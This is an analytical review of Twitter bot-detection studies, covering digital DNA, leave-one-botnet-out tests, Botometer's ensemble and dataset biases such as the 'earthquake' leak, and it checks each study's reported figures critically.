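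Part of that gap comes from how the team chose its workers. It kept only those who answered more than 70% of the test questions correctly, and the bots in those questions were traditional spambots from Yang and colleagues' data, so the workers could already recognise that kind of bot. They also judged accounts one at a time, while the team had labelled the social spambots by comparing the timelines of many accounts. The workers often failed to recognise a social spambot from a single profile, but they might have done much better if they had seen twenty of the Rome bots side by side.

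Cresci and colleagues also reported that the workers "rarely agreed" about the traditional spambots, based on a Fleiss' kappa of 0.007. But kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and chance alone produces a lot of agreement when most answers are the same. If each worker independently answered "spambot" for 82% of these accounts, a majority of three would be right 91% of the time and any two workers would agree on 70% of the accounts, yet kappa would be zero. The workers could therefore easily have agreed most of the time despite the low kappa.

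The same caution applies to the labels on the new bots. *Social Fingerprinting* reports that the two students who labelled them reached a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure for two raters) of 0.824 on the Rome bots but 0.351 on the Amazon bots. Chance agreement was high for the Amazon bots too, since 89% of the candidates were labelled "bot". A third annotator settled the disagreements.

### What detectors recognised

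To test the detectors, the team mixed the Rome bots with an equal number of humans and did the same for the Amazon bots. None of the detectors had been trained on purchased followers. Botometer, then called BotOrNot, had been trained on 15,000 bots and 15,000 humans from an older dataset. The team trained Yang and colleagues' classifier on its original spammers. The other three methods were unsupervised, meaning they group similar accounts without labelled examples.

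| Method | Rome bots caught | Humans flagged | Amazon bots caught | Humans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 8% | 8% | 51% | 8% |
| Botometer | 21% | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 17% | 14% | 41% | 15% |
| Miller and colleagues | 36% | 30% | 31% | 35% |
| Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | 94% | 6% | 93% | 9% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 2% | 86% | 0% |

The study reports that Botometer flagged 2% of the humans in the Amazon test. That can't be right, because Botometer's overall accuracy would then have to be at least 0.95, and the study gives 0.922. The other figures imply 8%, the same as in the Rome test, so the share of humans not flagged was probably 0.918, misprinted as 0.981.

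Botometer did very badly on the Rome bots and very well on the Amazon bots, and crowd workers also did worse on the Rome bots. If both groups belong to one new generation, results differ as much between two campaigns within that generation as they are supposed to differ between generations. The tests leave out the biggest new group, the Talnts promoters, so the two campaigns tested make up only 30% of the new bots and are a weak basis for a claim about bots in general.

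Yang and colleagues' classifier had caught 85% of the spammers in its own study, so the drops to 17% and 41% are steep. But the human accounts and the labelling method had changed too, so the new bots may not explain the whole drop. Cresci's review calls this failure "anecdotal evidence of bot evolution". *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) likewise found no systematic way, beyond anecdotes, to survey the capabilities of more advanced spam bots that use AI.

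The result for Ahmed and Abulaish is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of successive bot generations. Their method, published in 2013, uses only seven features, based on links, hashtags, mentions and retweets. In its original form it put all the accounts into one cluster. Cresci and colleagues first tried other settings and then replaced the clustering step, so the high scores may partly reflect tuning on the test accounts. Even so, features from 2013 contained enough information to separate these bots from these humans.

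### Comparing whole groups

Miller and colleagues' method also compares accounts, but 95 of its 126 features describe the text of posts, and the social spambots mostly posted quotations and retweets of genuine posts. Cresci and colleagues wanted a comparison that did not depend on the text. They reasoned that bots under one operator share a goal, so they must behave alike in some way, even if each looks human on its own. Several other teams had been working on similar ideas since 2012 or 2013. In Cresci's survey of 236 detectors, new detectors that analyse groups of accounts first outnumbered those that analyse single accounts in 2018.

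Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016), in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, introduced the version they called digital DNA. It writes each account's history as a string with one letter per action. In the alphabet of *Social Fingerprinting*, A is an ordinary post, C a reply and T a retweet. Here are three invented accounts:

- Account 1: AATTACTA
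- Account 2: CATTACTT
- Account 3: CCATATCA

Accounts 1 and 2 share the unbroken six-letter run ATTACT. The longest runs that all three accounts share, such as AT, have only two letters. For each group size k, the method finds the longest run that at least k accounts share. Its length never increases as k grows, and plotting it against k gives a curve.

For humans the curve drops almost at once, but for the bots it stays high. 400 of the Rome bots shared a run of 774 actions, and about 400 of the Amazon bots shared one of around 1,750. In a mixed group the curve falls steeply once the number of accounts exceeds the number of bots, so the detector flags the accounts that share the run just before the steepest drop. This method needs only the accounts' timelines, not labelled examples. When the team used labelled accounts to choose the cut-off instead, recall on the Amazon bots rose from 0.858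 to 0.961.

The encoding leaves out the wording and timing of posts, so two unconnected people who each write 500 ordinary posts in a row, with no replies or retweets, share a run of 500 letters. Such long matches were rare among the study's humans, though all of them had answered a stranger's question on Twitter. When the letters represented links, hashtags and mentions instead, the Amazon bots no longer stood out from the humans.

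The method also needs enough bots to compare. In groups of 5,000 accounts, its Matthews correlation was lower when 1% of them were bots than when 10% were. Cresci's review adds that a group detector can miss small, loosely coordinated sets of bots and mistake tightly coordinated people for bots.

These bots could also be caught without comparing groups. *Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks* (2020) describes a neural network that works from the words of posts and performed about as well as digital DNA on the same two test sets. Other researchers turned the digital DNA strings back into features for a classifier. *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods* (2021) describes one such detector, which measures how far each string compresses, much as *TRACE-Bot* does.

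### Evolving bots in a simulation

If operators learned how digital DNA works, they could try to make their bots' histories look less alike. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2019) simulated this with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the improvements. Each candidate was a group of bots, and each bot was only a string of 2,000 actions. The algorithm altered actions, recombined strings and moved bots between groups, then scored each group by how closely its curve of shared runs matched that of 3,474 real people. After up to 20,000 rounds, the area under the bots' curve was within 3% of the humans'.

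The team then mixed some of the evolved bots with humans and ran the digital DNA detector. In the paper's text, F1 falls from 0.923 to about 0.260, but the results table gives 0.298, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The detector was useless at either score. By the table's figures, it flagged 21% of the bots and 20% of the humans.

The starting figure of 0.923 is the detector's earlier score on the Amazon bots, but the evolved bots did not descend from those. The program started from identical artificial strings, each with 1,000 copies of one letter followed by 500 of each of the others. The figures therefore compare one real campaign with one synthetic population, and the comparison leaves out the intermediate steps of a real operator's adaptation.

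The paper also reports that content-based detectors failed, but Miller and colleagues' method had a higher F1 on the evolved bots (0.480) than in the earlier test the paper compares it with (0.435). That earlier test used the Rome bots, not the Amazon ones. The evolved bots had no text, profile or followers, so any result from a content-based detector is hard to interpret.

Individual evolved bots could be distinguished from humans because their actions were too irregular. The entropy of their actions, scaled so that 1 means every action is equally likely, averaged about 1, compared with 0.8 for humans. People tend to favour some actions over others. For example, an account whose actions are 65% posts, 22% replies and 13% retweets has an entropy of about 0.8. Cresci and colleagues suggested adding such a measure to the detector. An operator who knew about it could presumably include entropy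 in the score that the program optimises, but the paper does not test this.

The score rewarded only resemblance to humans, so the evolved bots, unlike real ones, did not have to promote anything. If accounts with such varied histories all retweeted the same candidate within minutes, a detector could still find them by comparing which posts they retweeted and when. The strings of letters do not record this information.

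## Do detectors recognise kinds of bots left out of their training data?

Older detectors failed on the Rome bots, but other things besides the bots had changed since the detectors were trained. Leaving one kind of bot out of the training data and then testing on it comes closer to isolating the effect of a new kind of bot. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *LOBO* on about 20 kinds of bots, including purchased followers and social spambots. The name stands for "leave one botnet out". A botnet is a group of bots under one operator, though several of the kinds they used were not single botnets.

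### How the test works

The team gathered more than 1.5 million bots, most of them from three sources. About 700,000 came from DeBot, a detector that looks for accounts with suspiciously synchronised posts. Another 500,000 were "Bursty bots", which posted a few disguised links right after registering and then stopped posting. The 357,000 "Star Wars bots" posted only quotations from Star Wars novels. The other groups were much smaller, some with only a few dozen accounts.

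To find humans, the researchers started from one real user, moved on to the accounts that user followed, and continued for up to four steps. This gave them over a million English-speaking accounts. They assumed that real people rarely follow bots, which is reasonable, but this method favours accounts with many followers, so quiet readers with few followers are probably rare in the sample.

The classifier used 30 features from profiles and posts, such as follower counts, links, hashtags and the similarity between an account's posts. It used no relationship features. The published feature list also includes the account's ID number. Twitter issued these numbers in roughly increasing order, so an ID shows an account's approximate registration date. The Star Wars bots' IDs all fall within a limited range. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise some botnets by registration date alone.

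The most useful version of the experiment gives every kind of bot the same weight:

1. Draw 500 accounts at random from each kind of bot that has more than 500, and an equal total number of humans.
2. Put 70% of each group into the training set and keep 30% for testing.
3. Train a "full model" on the whole training set.
4. Remove one kind of bot from the training set and train a second model, the "LOBO model", on the rest.
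5. Run the LOBO model on the kind of bot it has not seen, and count how many it flags.

The team did this 100 times for each kind of bot and averaged the results. The last step uses only bots, so it measures recall but not false alarms.

| Kind of bot left out of training | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Bursty bots | 98.1% |
| Bots that attacked a journalist in August 2017 | 89.8% |
| Purchased followers from twittertechnology | 88.8% |
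| Fake followers in the 2017 data | 86.7% |
| Accounts flagged by DeBot | 84.8% |
| Bots that approached researchers' decoy accounts | 77.9% |
| Bots with about 100,000 followers | 66.0% |
| Star Wars bots | 62.0% |
| Rome retweeters | 49.2% |
| A class labelled "U", which the paper does not define | 39.4% |
| Spammers collected by Yang, Harkreader and Gu | 2.2% |
| Job-offer bots, second group | 2.0% |
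| Promoters of the Talnts app | 0.7% |

The LOBO models caught 57.51% on average. Echeverría and colleagues compare this with 94.29% for the full model, but that figure is probably not recall. It barely varies between kinds of bots (from 93.90% to 95.16%) and is very close to the full model's 93.93% accuracy on all test accounts, including humans. The reported figure for class U is 95.16%, but in a later experiment, a model with 256 class U examples in its training data caught only 69.6% of the remaining class U bots, so the full model, with 350 examples, is unlikely to have caught 95%.

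The later experiment allows a fairer comparison. Averaged over the same 13 kinds, recall was 58.5% with no examples of the kind being tested and 91.7% with 256. The gap is 33 percentage points instead of 37, so the main finding still holds.

### Newness does not predict failure

The app promoters had the lowest score, 0.71%. Echeverría and colleagues call this class the Rome retweeters, but it has 3,320 accounts and there were only 991 Rome bots. Cresci and colleagues found 3,322 promoters of the Talnts app still active, so the two names were almost certainly swapped in the description.

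The Talnts bots' low number of posts was not enough for the model to detect them. The model did much better on the Rome bots, even though they had thousands of followers. In a larger version of the experiment, the full model wrongly flagged 1.1% of humans. If that rate was similar here, a Talnts bot was less likely to be flagged than a human.

The models did almost as badly on two groups of traditional spambots, catching 2.19% of the spammers from Yang, Harkreader and Gu and 1.97% of the job-offer bots. The average account in both groups dates from 2009. The models caught 89.82% of the bots from the attack in August 2017, one of the most recent campaigns in the collection. A detector can evidently miss old, crude bots if its training data contain nothing similar, so the poor results on social spambots don't show that those bots were a new generation that older training data could not cover.

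### Were the purchased followers really left out?

The models caught 86.65% of the fake followers in the 2017 data and 88.79% of those from twittertechnology. The sizes of the datasets suggest a simpler explanation for these scores than that a detector can recognise purchased followers by learning from other kinds of bots.

| Dataset in the LOBO study | Accounts bought in 2013 | Accounts still available |
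|---|---|---|
| Fastfollowerz | 1,169 | 33 |
| Intertwitter | 1,337 | 64 |
| Twittertechnology | 845 | 624 |
| **Total of the three** | 3,351 | 721 |
| "Fake followers" from the 2017 data | 3,351 | 721 |

Echeverría and colleagues treated the fake followers in the 2017 data as a separate class from the three sellers' accounts. But Cresci and colleagues say they made the 2017 set by merging the accounts they had bought from these three sellers in April 2013. Both versions start with 3,351 accounts and end with 721. They very probably contain the same accounts, although the LOBO study does not compare account IDs to confirm this.

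If the accounts are the same, removing one fake-follower class from training left copies of many of its accounts in the other. The balanced experiment trained on 350 accounts from each class. When the team tested on the 2017 set, the training data still included 350 twittertechnology accounts, which would make up 49% (350/721) of the 2017 set. The expected share is the same when the test is on twittertechnology. The model would therefore have already seen about half of the test accounts, labelled as bots, and most of the others came from the same seller.

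The larger version of the experiment, which included the small classes, supports the same conclusion, but the column headings in its results don't match the text. According to the text, the model recognised some classes less well after training on them, yet the column headed "accuracy gain" has no negative numbers. The headings seem to have moved one column to the left. The supposed gain for the 64 Intertwitter accounts is 73.44%, which is 47 out of 64, so it is almost certainly the share of those accounts that the LOBO model caught. The average quoted in the text, 54.88%, still doesn't match any column.

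On this reading, leaving a class of purchased followers out of training made little difference:

- Fastfollowerz: 80.0% caught with the class in training, 69.7% without it.
- Intertwitter: 72.2% with, 73.4% without.
- Twittertechnology: 73.5% with, 69.9% without.
- The 2017 set: 75.1% with, 68.8% without.

The first two comparisons use very few accounts. But for the Talnts bots, which had no duplicate class, recall fell from 98.3% to 0.4%.

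Duplicates may not be the whole explanation. The Bursty bots also had few posts and no followers, so a model could have learned from them that idle, unpopular accounts are bots. Testing this would have required removing all four classes of purchased followers at once, which the team did not do. The scores of 86.65% and 88.79% therefore don't show that a detector recognises purchased followers it has never seen.

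The 721 surviving accounts are also a skewed sample of the original purchase. Twittertechnology supplied 25% of the accounts bought in 2013 but 87% of the survivors, and its accounts had been the most active of the three sellers' from the start. Any later test on this dataset therefore mostly measures recall on Twittertechnology's accounts.

### A few examples can be enough

Echeverría and colleagues next asked how many examples a model needs before it recognises a new kind of bot. They started with a model trained without any bots of that kind, moved a few at random from the test set to the training set, retrained the model, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with up to 256 bots and averaged the results over 50 runs.

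| Kind of bot | No examples | 4 | 8 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talnts promoters | 0.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Job-offer bots, second group | 4.0% | 51.9% | 85.3% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Star Wars bots | 59.4% | 89.4% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Spammers from Yang, Harkreader and Gu | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 49.4% | 81.6% |
| Bots that approached decoy accounts | 80.0% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
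| Fake followers in the 2017 data | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.8% | 87.6% | 90.6% |

Adding only 32 examples to the training data raised recall on the Talnts bots from 0.8% to 94.9%. The 30 features therefore contained enough information to distinguish these bots from people, but the first model had not learned how to use it.

The differences between the rows probably depend largely on how alike the bots in each group are. The Talnts promoters all worked for one campaign, so a few of them represent the rest well. The spammers from Yang, Harkreader and Gu probably had many operators, and 32 examples raised recall only to 49.4%. Recall barely improved for the bots caught with decoy accounts, which were mixed in with the humans in a plot of the features. It also improved very little for the fake followers, as one would expect if the training data already included many of them.

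Botometer's scores on the Rome bots suggest that the same thing happens outside an experiment. Botometer caught 21% of them in the 2017 study, but in the LOBO study it gave 92% of the 551 still available a score above 0.5. Its developers had probably added the 2017 data to its training set between the two studies, since a list of that training set published in 2019 includes the data. The loss of some bots before the LOBO study might explain some of the change, but not much, because nearly all of the Rome bots were still active in the 2017 study.

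The learning curves somewhat overstate how quickly detectors would learn to recognise a new botnet in practice. The experiment draws its 32 examples at random from an already identified botnet, but an investigator who discovers a new one will probably start with its clumsiest accounts. Some of the fast learning may also come from shared registration dates, which would not help detect the same operator's next batch of accounts.

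### Choosing which bots to learn from

*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) found that training a detector on all the available datasets gave worse results than leaving some out. If detectors fail because their training data are too narrow, adding more datasets may therefore not fix them.

Yang and colleagues, who included developers of Botometer, wanted a detector fast enough to check every public post on Twitter. Their detector used 20 features, all taken from the account's profile. They left out account age as a feature because it depends on when researchers collected the data, but they still used it to calculate rates, such as posts per hour since registration. They found that including age as a feature made the detector less accurate, although it had been the second most important profile feature in the 2015 study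 of purchased followers.

They first trained a random forest on each of 11 datasets and tested it on each of the others. No dataset produced a detector that worked well on all the others. Some AUCs were below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rank humans as more bot-like than bots. Datasets whose bots were easy for other detectors to catch were not noticeably better for training (correlation 0.18, p = 0.6).

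The team then took eight datasets on which Botometer had been trained and trained a random forest on each of the 247 combinations that contained both bots and humans. They ranked the forests on six tests: performance on each of four datasets outside the training pool, cross-validation, and agreement with Botometer on 100,000 random accounts. They chose the forest with the lowest product of its six ranks.

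These are the AUCs on the four outside datasets. The last two columns show the second- and third-placed combinations, which differ only in whether they include a set of 1,087 fake followers that researchers bought from several companies.

| Outside dataset | Botometer | All eight datasets | Winner (five datasets) | Four datasets | Same four plus purchased followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified users | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
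| Accounts discussing the 2018 US midterms | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Accounts labelled by students | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Accounts retweeting in Italian | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding the purchased followers did not improve any of the four results. The four datasets already included the 2017 collection, which has its own fake followers, so this shows only that adding a second set of purchased followers did not help. The differences of 0.01 are too small to show that it made the results worse.

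The three best combinations all left out the same two large datasets, one of older bots caught with decoy accounts and one of bots that shared links to scam sites. These two contained 79% of the bots in the eight datasets. A forest trained on all eight was therefore trained mostly on two kinds of bots, which could explain why it did worse.

Selection helped a lot on the midterm accounts but much less on the two harder datasets. The selected model's AUC of 0.60 on the Italian accounts is not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Forests trained and tested within the Italian and student-labelled datasets reached 0.87 and 0.84, so the profile features in those datasets held some useful information that the selected model had not learned to use from the other datasets.

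In cross-validation, the winning detector's best F1 was 0.94, with a recall of 0.93. On the four outside datasets, F1 fell to 0.77 and recall to 0.68, even though the team lowered the threshold from 0.48 to 0.32 to get the best result. Both outside figures are likely to be too high, because the team used the same four datasets to help select the detector from 247 candidates and to set the threshold. A fair estimate would need another dataset that was not used for either choice.

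### One classifier for each kind of bot

Much of the same group then tried to keep all the bots in the training data without letting the largest datasets dominate (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020, *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*). They had observed that different features matter for different kinds of bots. In the 2017 data, the most informative feature for telling fake followers from other bots was the ratio of friends to followers. For traditional spambots it was variation in how often they used adjectives, and for social spambots it was a measure of the emotional tone of their posts.

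The researchers trained a separate random forest for each of several kinds of bot: simple bots, spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and a remainder. They trained each forest on one kind of bot and an equal number of humans, and also trained a general forest on all the accounts. To classify an account, they use each specialised forest's score as a score for "bot", and 1 minus the general forest's score as the score for "human". The account gets the label with the highest score.

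Suppose the general forest gives an account a bot score of 0.35, which alone would class it as human at a threshold of 0.5. This counts as a score of 0.65 for "human". If the fake-follower forest gives 0.80 and the other specialised forests give less, 0.80 is the highest score and becomes the account's score. If the highest specialised score were only 0.60, it would be below 0.65, and the account's score would stay at 0.35. The published method also adjusts the scores afterwards. An account can therefore be flagged for strongly resembling just one known kind of bot, but each extra forest adds another chance of flagging a person by mistake.

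The team compared this ensemble with the previous version of Botometer on datasets outside the training data:

| Test | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six datasets, old Botometer | 42% | 52% | 47% |
| Average of six datasets, ensemble | 84% | 64% | 73% |
| Combined dataset, old Botometer | 77% | 70% | 73% |
| Combined dataset, ensemble | 86% | 70% | 77% |

The ensemble does much better on average over six datasets, but three of them are problematic. One has only 27 bots, and the other two share the same bots, many of which were in the ensemble's training data. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues disclose this overlap and report that after they removed the shared source from training, the ensemble still beat the old Botometer, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.80 on those two datasets. The overlap therefore can't explain the whole gain.

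The combined dataset pools the accounts and removes duplicates, so the tiny dataset has little weight. F1 rose by only four points on this test. The combined dataset has 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans, so the ensemble's recall of 86% and precision of 70% imply that it flagged about 39% of the humans, compared with about 35% for the old version. Balanced accuracy therefore rose only from about 0.71 to 0.73. At those rates, if one account in fifty were a bot, only about 4% of the accounts flagged by the ensemble would be bots. The test may be harder than most, because about three quarters of its bots came from a dataset whose creators had identified them by comparing timelines. A detector that scores accounts one at a time cannot make those comparisons.

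The ensemble, which became version 4 of Botometer, had a clearer advantage in learning about new bots. The team added labelled accounts from an unseen dataset, 50 at a time. The old Botometer had to retrain one forest on these and more than 67,000 earlier examples, so the new ones had little influence. The ensemble only had to train one new forest, and its F1 rose faster. New examples have more influence when there are fewer old ones, which helps to explain why 32 examples made such a difference in the LOBO study, where no other kind of bot had more than 500.

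### Later attempts

Newer kinds of models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *BotSSCL* (Akhtar, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that first learns to represent accounts without using their labels. Akhtar and colleagues trained it on one of two datasets from 2017 and tested it on the other. F1 fell from 77% to 68% in one direction and from 79% to 67% in the other. The F1 of an older detector, BotHunter, fell from 61% to 51% and from 70% to 47%. The paper calls this a leave-one-botnet-out test, but both datasets mix many kinds of bots, and the human accounts also differ between them.

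*BotMoE* (2023) describes a detector that sends accounts from different communities to different specialised networks. Its average accuracy on communities left out of training was 80.84%, about one point better than the best earlier method. Leaving out a community is a different test from leaving out a kind of bot, because a new community can contain familiar kinds of bots.

*A one-class classification approach for bot detection on Twitter* describes a detector that is trained only on legitimate accounts and flags accounts that deviate from them. It reached an AUC above 0.89 on several kinds of bots. Training without bots avoids the problem of choosing too narrow a range of them, but it makes the detector depend entirely on which legitimate accounts are used.

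## Do detectors fail because bots changed or because of how the datasets were made?

Researchers usually collect a dataset's bots in one way and its people in another, so a classifier can score well just by learning to tell the two collection methods apart. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues examined eleven public Twitter datasets to see how far this explains the field's near-perfect scores. The eleven include the 2015 data, whose bots are the followers bought in 2013, and the 2017 data, which add the social spambots.

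### One question is enough

Hays and colleagues trained decision trees that classify an account using at most four yes/no questions. For each dataset, they used only the kinds of features the best published detector used, and they kept the smallest tree that scored within 2.5% of their best one. The last column below is the tree's score plus the gap they reported.

| Dataset | Questions per account, at most | Accuracy of the tree | Best published accuracy |
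|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 data: spambots and purchased followers | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| TwiBot-20: accounts connected to well-known users | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Accounts caught with decoys, 2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 2015 data: purchased followers | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Retweeters of Italian posts, 2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

On the 2017 data, a one-question decision tree can classify accounts by whether they have ever tweeted the word "earthquake", labelling those that have as human and the rest as bots. Calling every account a bot would give an accuracy of 0.76, because the data contain 10,894 bots and 3,474 people. But the tree also has a balanced accuracy of 0.97, correctly identifying roughly 99% of the bots and 95% of the people.

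The word "earthquake" got into the data through an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted the word and asked what was happening around them. Anyone who gave a sensible answer was evidently human, so Cresci and colleagues reused these people as their certified humans. The bots came from sources such as a mayoral campaign, an app promotion and follower sellers, and had no particular reason to mention earthquakes. As a result, the word separated humans from bots almost perfectly in the combined dataset. The same rule would be useless on Twitter as a whole because it would flag everyone who had never tweeted about an earthquake as a bot.

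In the first version of their reply, Cresci and colleagues called this a textbook case of feature leakage, meaning that the classifier had information it would not have in real use. They wrote that Hays and colleagues had exploited their knowledge of the keyword. But Hays and colleagues say that they gave the tree every word in the posts as a possible feature, that training selected "earthquake", and that they looked at the accounts only afterwards, to find out why. The leak is therefore in the dataset, and any detector that reads the posts can use it.

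Cresci and colleagues also objected that comparing a tree tailored to one dataset with a general detector is unfair. They have a point, since a neural network can match the tree's score without relying on the same word as the tree. But Hays and colleagues say they don't recommend the trees as detectors. Their comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a score of 0.98 on the 2017 data is no evidence that a detector has learned anything about bots.

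According to Fast Company Middle East, a second question, whether the account has liked more than 16 tweets, works about as well on the same data. This probably reflects how the bots behaved, since most of the spammer groups that Hays and colleagues examined liked few tweets or none. The difference is real, but an operator could remove it with a few lines of code. A simple rule can therefore work either because the researchers selected people in an unusual way or because the bots were crude, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which.

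In TwiBot-20, the tree tests only whether Twitter had verified the account. The dataset's makers started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled every verified account human. In the 2011 data, the tree relies heavily on the registration date. The researchers collected spammers for about eight months from December 2009, and very few of those accounts were more than a month old when collection began. The Italian retweeter data, where the trees did worst, also reflects how it was made. Its makers identified bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets, and the best published detector measures that timing, but Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data.

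### From one dataset to another

If these datasets all sampled the same two populations, a detector trained on one should work on the others. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. They left out the eleventh, which mostly combines other datasets. The forests used each account's number of followers, friends and posts and, where available, the number of Twitter lists that included it.

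Of the 90 tests on a different dataset, 65 gave a balanced accuracy of 0.60 or less, and 16 gave less than 0.50, which is worse than guessing. This can happen if, for example, the bots are more active than the people in the training data but less active than the people in the test data.

The random forest trained on the 2015 data is the most direct test of how well a detector trained on purchased followers recognises other bots. The table compares its results, as Hays and colleagues report them, with those of models trained on other datasets and tested on the 2015 data.

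| Other dataset | Trained on purchased followers, tested on this | Trained on this, tested on purchased followers |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers from Yang, Harkreader and Gu | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 2017 data (shares the purchased followers) | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Accounts caught with decoys, 2011 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Accounts discussing the 2018 US midterms | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Accounts that Botometer users reported as misclassified | 0.56 | 0.68 |
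| TwiBot-20 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Accounts posting about stocks, 2018 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Retweeters of Italian posts, 2019 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Accounts sampled from Twitter's live stream, 2017 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The forest scored 0.98 on the held-out fifth of its own dataset, but it was close to guessing on five of the other nine datasets. It may have labelled nearly all of the live-stream accounts as human. Those accounts were included because they had posted, so a forest that has learned to flag idle accounts would find few among them.

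The forest's balanced accuracy of 0.71 on the 2017 data is inflated because purchased followers make up 31% of that dataset's bots, and the forest had trained on most of them. If it caught 98% of these followers and correctly classified 90% to 100% of the people, it needed to catch only 17% to 32% of the other bots to reach 0.71. Without the purchased followers, its balanced accuracy would then have been about 0.6.

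Leaving the 2017 data aside, forests trained on the other datasets did better on the purchased followers (0.68 on average) than forests trained on the purchased followers did on those datasets (0.59). Even so, the purchased followers are not unusually bad training data. Averaged over tests on the other nine datasets, the 2015 dataset was the fourth best of the ten to train on. These forests used only a few counts as features, but Hays and colleagues report similar overall results when they used every feature that two datasets had in common.

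### Time does not explain the failures

Most of the results don't support the idea that detectors fail because bots changed over time. The exception is that detectors trained on the purchased followers worked better on two older collections of spammers than on most of the later datasets. If bots changed steadily, detectors should work better on datasets from about the same time. But tests between datasets whose names are dated at most a year apart average 0.575, and tests between datasets further apart average 0.570 after removing the pairs that share accounts. These dates are rough, since a dataset's accounts can be several years older than its publication, but even datasets from the same year often failed on each other. The live-stream data and the 2017 spambot data scored 0.47 and 0.49 in the two directions.

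Hays and colleagues attribute most of the good results to shared accounts or to similar collection methods within one research group. Shared accounts could explain the score of 0.93 between the two datasets with purchased followers. Similar methods within one group don't explain the 0.88 for a random forest trained on the 2017 data and tested on the midterm accounts, because a different group, the team behind Botometer, collected the midterm accounts. The bots or the people in these two datasets may have been alike.

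Hays and colleagues also trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out. Balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57 for six of the ten. It was higher for the 2015 data (0.83), the 2017 data (0.84), the midterm accounts (0.77) and the spammers from Yang, Harkreader and Gu (0.62).

The last of these results is informative because the 2017 data include the same spammers, so leaving out their original dataset did not remove them from training. The published accuracy and F1 imply that the forest caught about 99% of the spammers but also flagged about 75% of the people in that dataset. The detector failed even though the bots were accounts it had trained on, because it had not seen people like these. On the live-stream data, it instead missed most of the bots, catching about 14% of them and flagging about 8% of the people.

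The rest of the training data may also matter, because models trained on different bots had very different success with the same spammers. The LOBO models, trained on a dozen other kinds of bots, caught 2% of them. The forest trained only on purchased followers had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, so it must have caught at least 62%, even if it classified every human account correctly. However, the two studies also used different human accounts and different features, and either could account for the gap.

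### Two purchases of fake followers

A detector may fail on other datasets only because they contain other kinds of bots. To test this, Hays and colleagues grouped the bots by kind and trained decision trees to predict which dataset an account came from. If two collections of fake followers were fair samples of those on sale, a tree should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

A decision tree with one question could tell the followers bought in 2013 from the 1,087 that Botometer's developers later bought elsewhere, with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. A tree with up to four questions separated fake followers from people with an accuracy of 0.94. By this measure, two purchases of the same product differed about as clearly as fake followers differ from humans. But the purchases were years apart as well as from different sellers, and a question about registration date could separate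 them even if the accounts behaved the same way. The result shows that neither purchase covers the market, but not whether the sellers or the years made the difference.

The human accounts also differed between datasets. A small decision tree identified which of six groups a human account came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.17 for guessing.

Hays and colleagues conclude that collecting many more datasets in the same way would not produce detectors that generalise much better. Schutzman told MIT Sloan that researchers had often collected data for narrow purposes, which others then "uncritically reused" for general bot detection. The purchased followers fit this description. Cresci and colleagues bought them to build a tool for auditing somebody's followers, and a detector of idle accounts was reasonable for that job.

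### Could anyone build a better dataset?

Cresci and colleagues published the later version of the reply in *Social Science Computer Review* in 2025, joined by Yang and Menczer, two developers of Botometer. It makes the more basic argument that bots come in botnets, and that accounts one operator creates for one purpose will resemble each other, so any collection of bots will look peculiar. Avoiding this would require a random sample of all bots, which nobody can draw because the operators are hiding. Cresci and colleagues therefore think the bias usually comes from the nature of bots and not from careless researchers.

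This argument is convincing for the bots, since no collection method could have made the promoters of the Talnts app diverse. But it doesn't explain the clues on the human side, such as the tweets about earthquakes from people in the 2017 data, or the labelling of every verified account in TwiBot-20 as human. Researchers can't list all the bots on Twitter, but they could draw random account numbers and recruit people from among them, including those who rarely tweet. Labelling those people reliably would be slow and expensive, though, and the least active might never answer.

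Cresci and colleagues also point out that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples. Methods that compare groups of accounts, such as digital DNA, don't learn the difference between the two halves of a dataset, so they can't learn to rely on "earthquake". The criticism of the datasets therefore applies to the feature-based detectors that learned from purchased followers, but not to every detector.

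The two sides agree on the facts more than their language suggests. Cresci and colleagues list earlier studies, including LOBO, that had already found poor generalisation. They complain that Hays and colleagues present the finding as new. Cresci and colleagues also recommend testing every detector on known bots with different characteristics and on unknown bots in real use.

### When the labels are wrong

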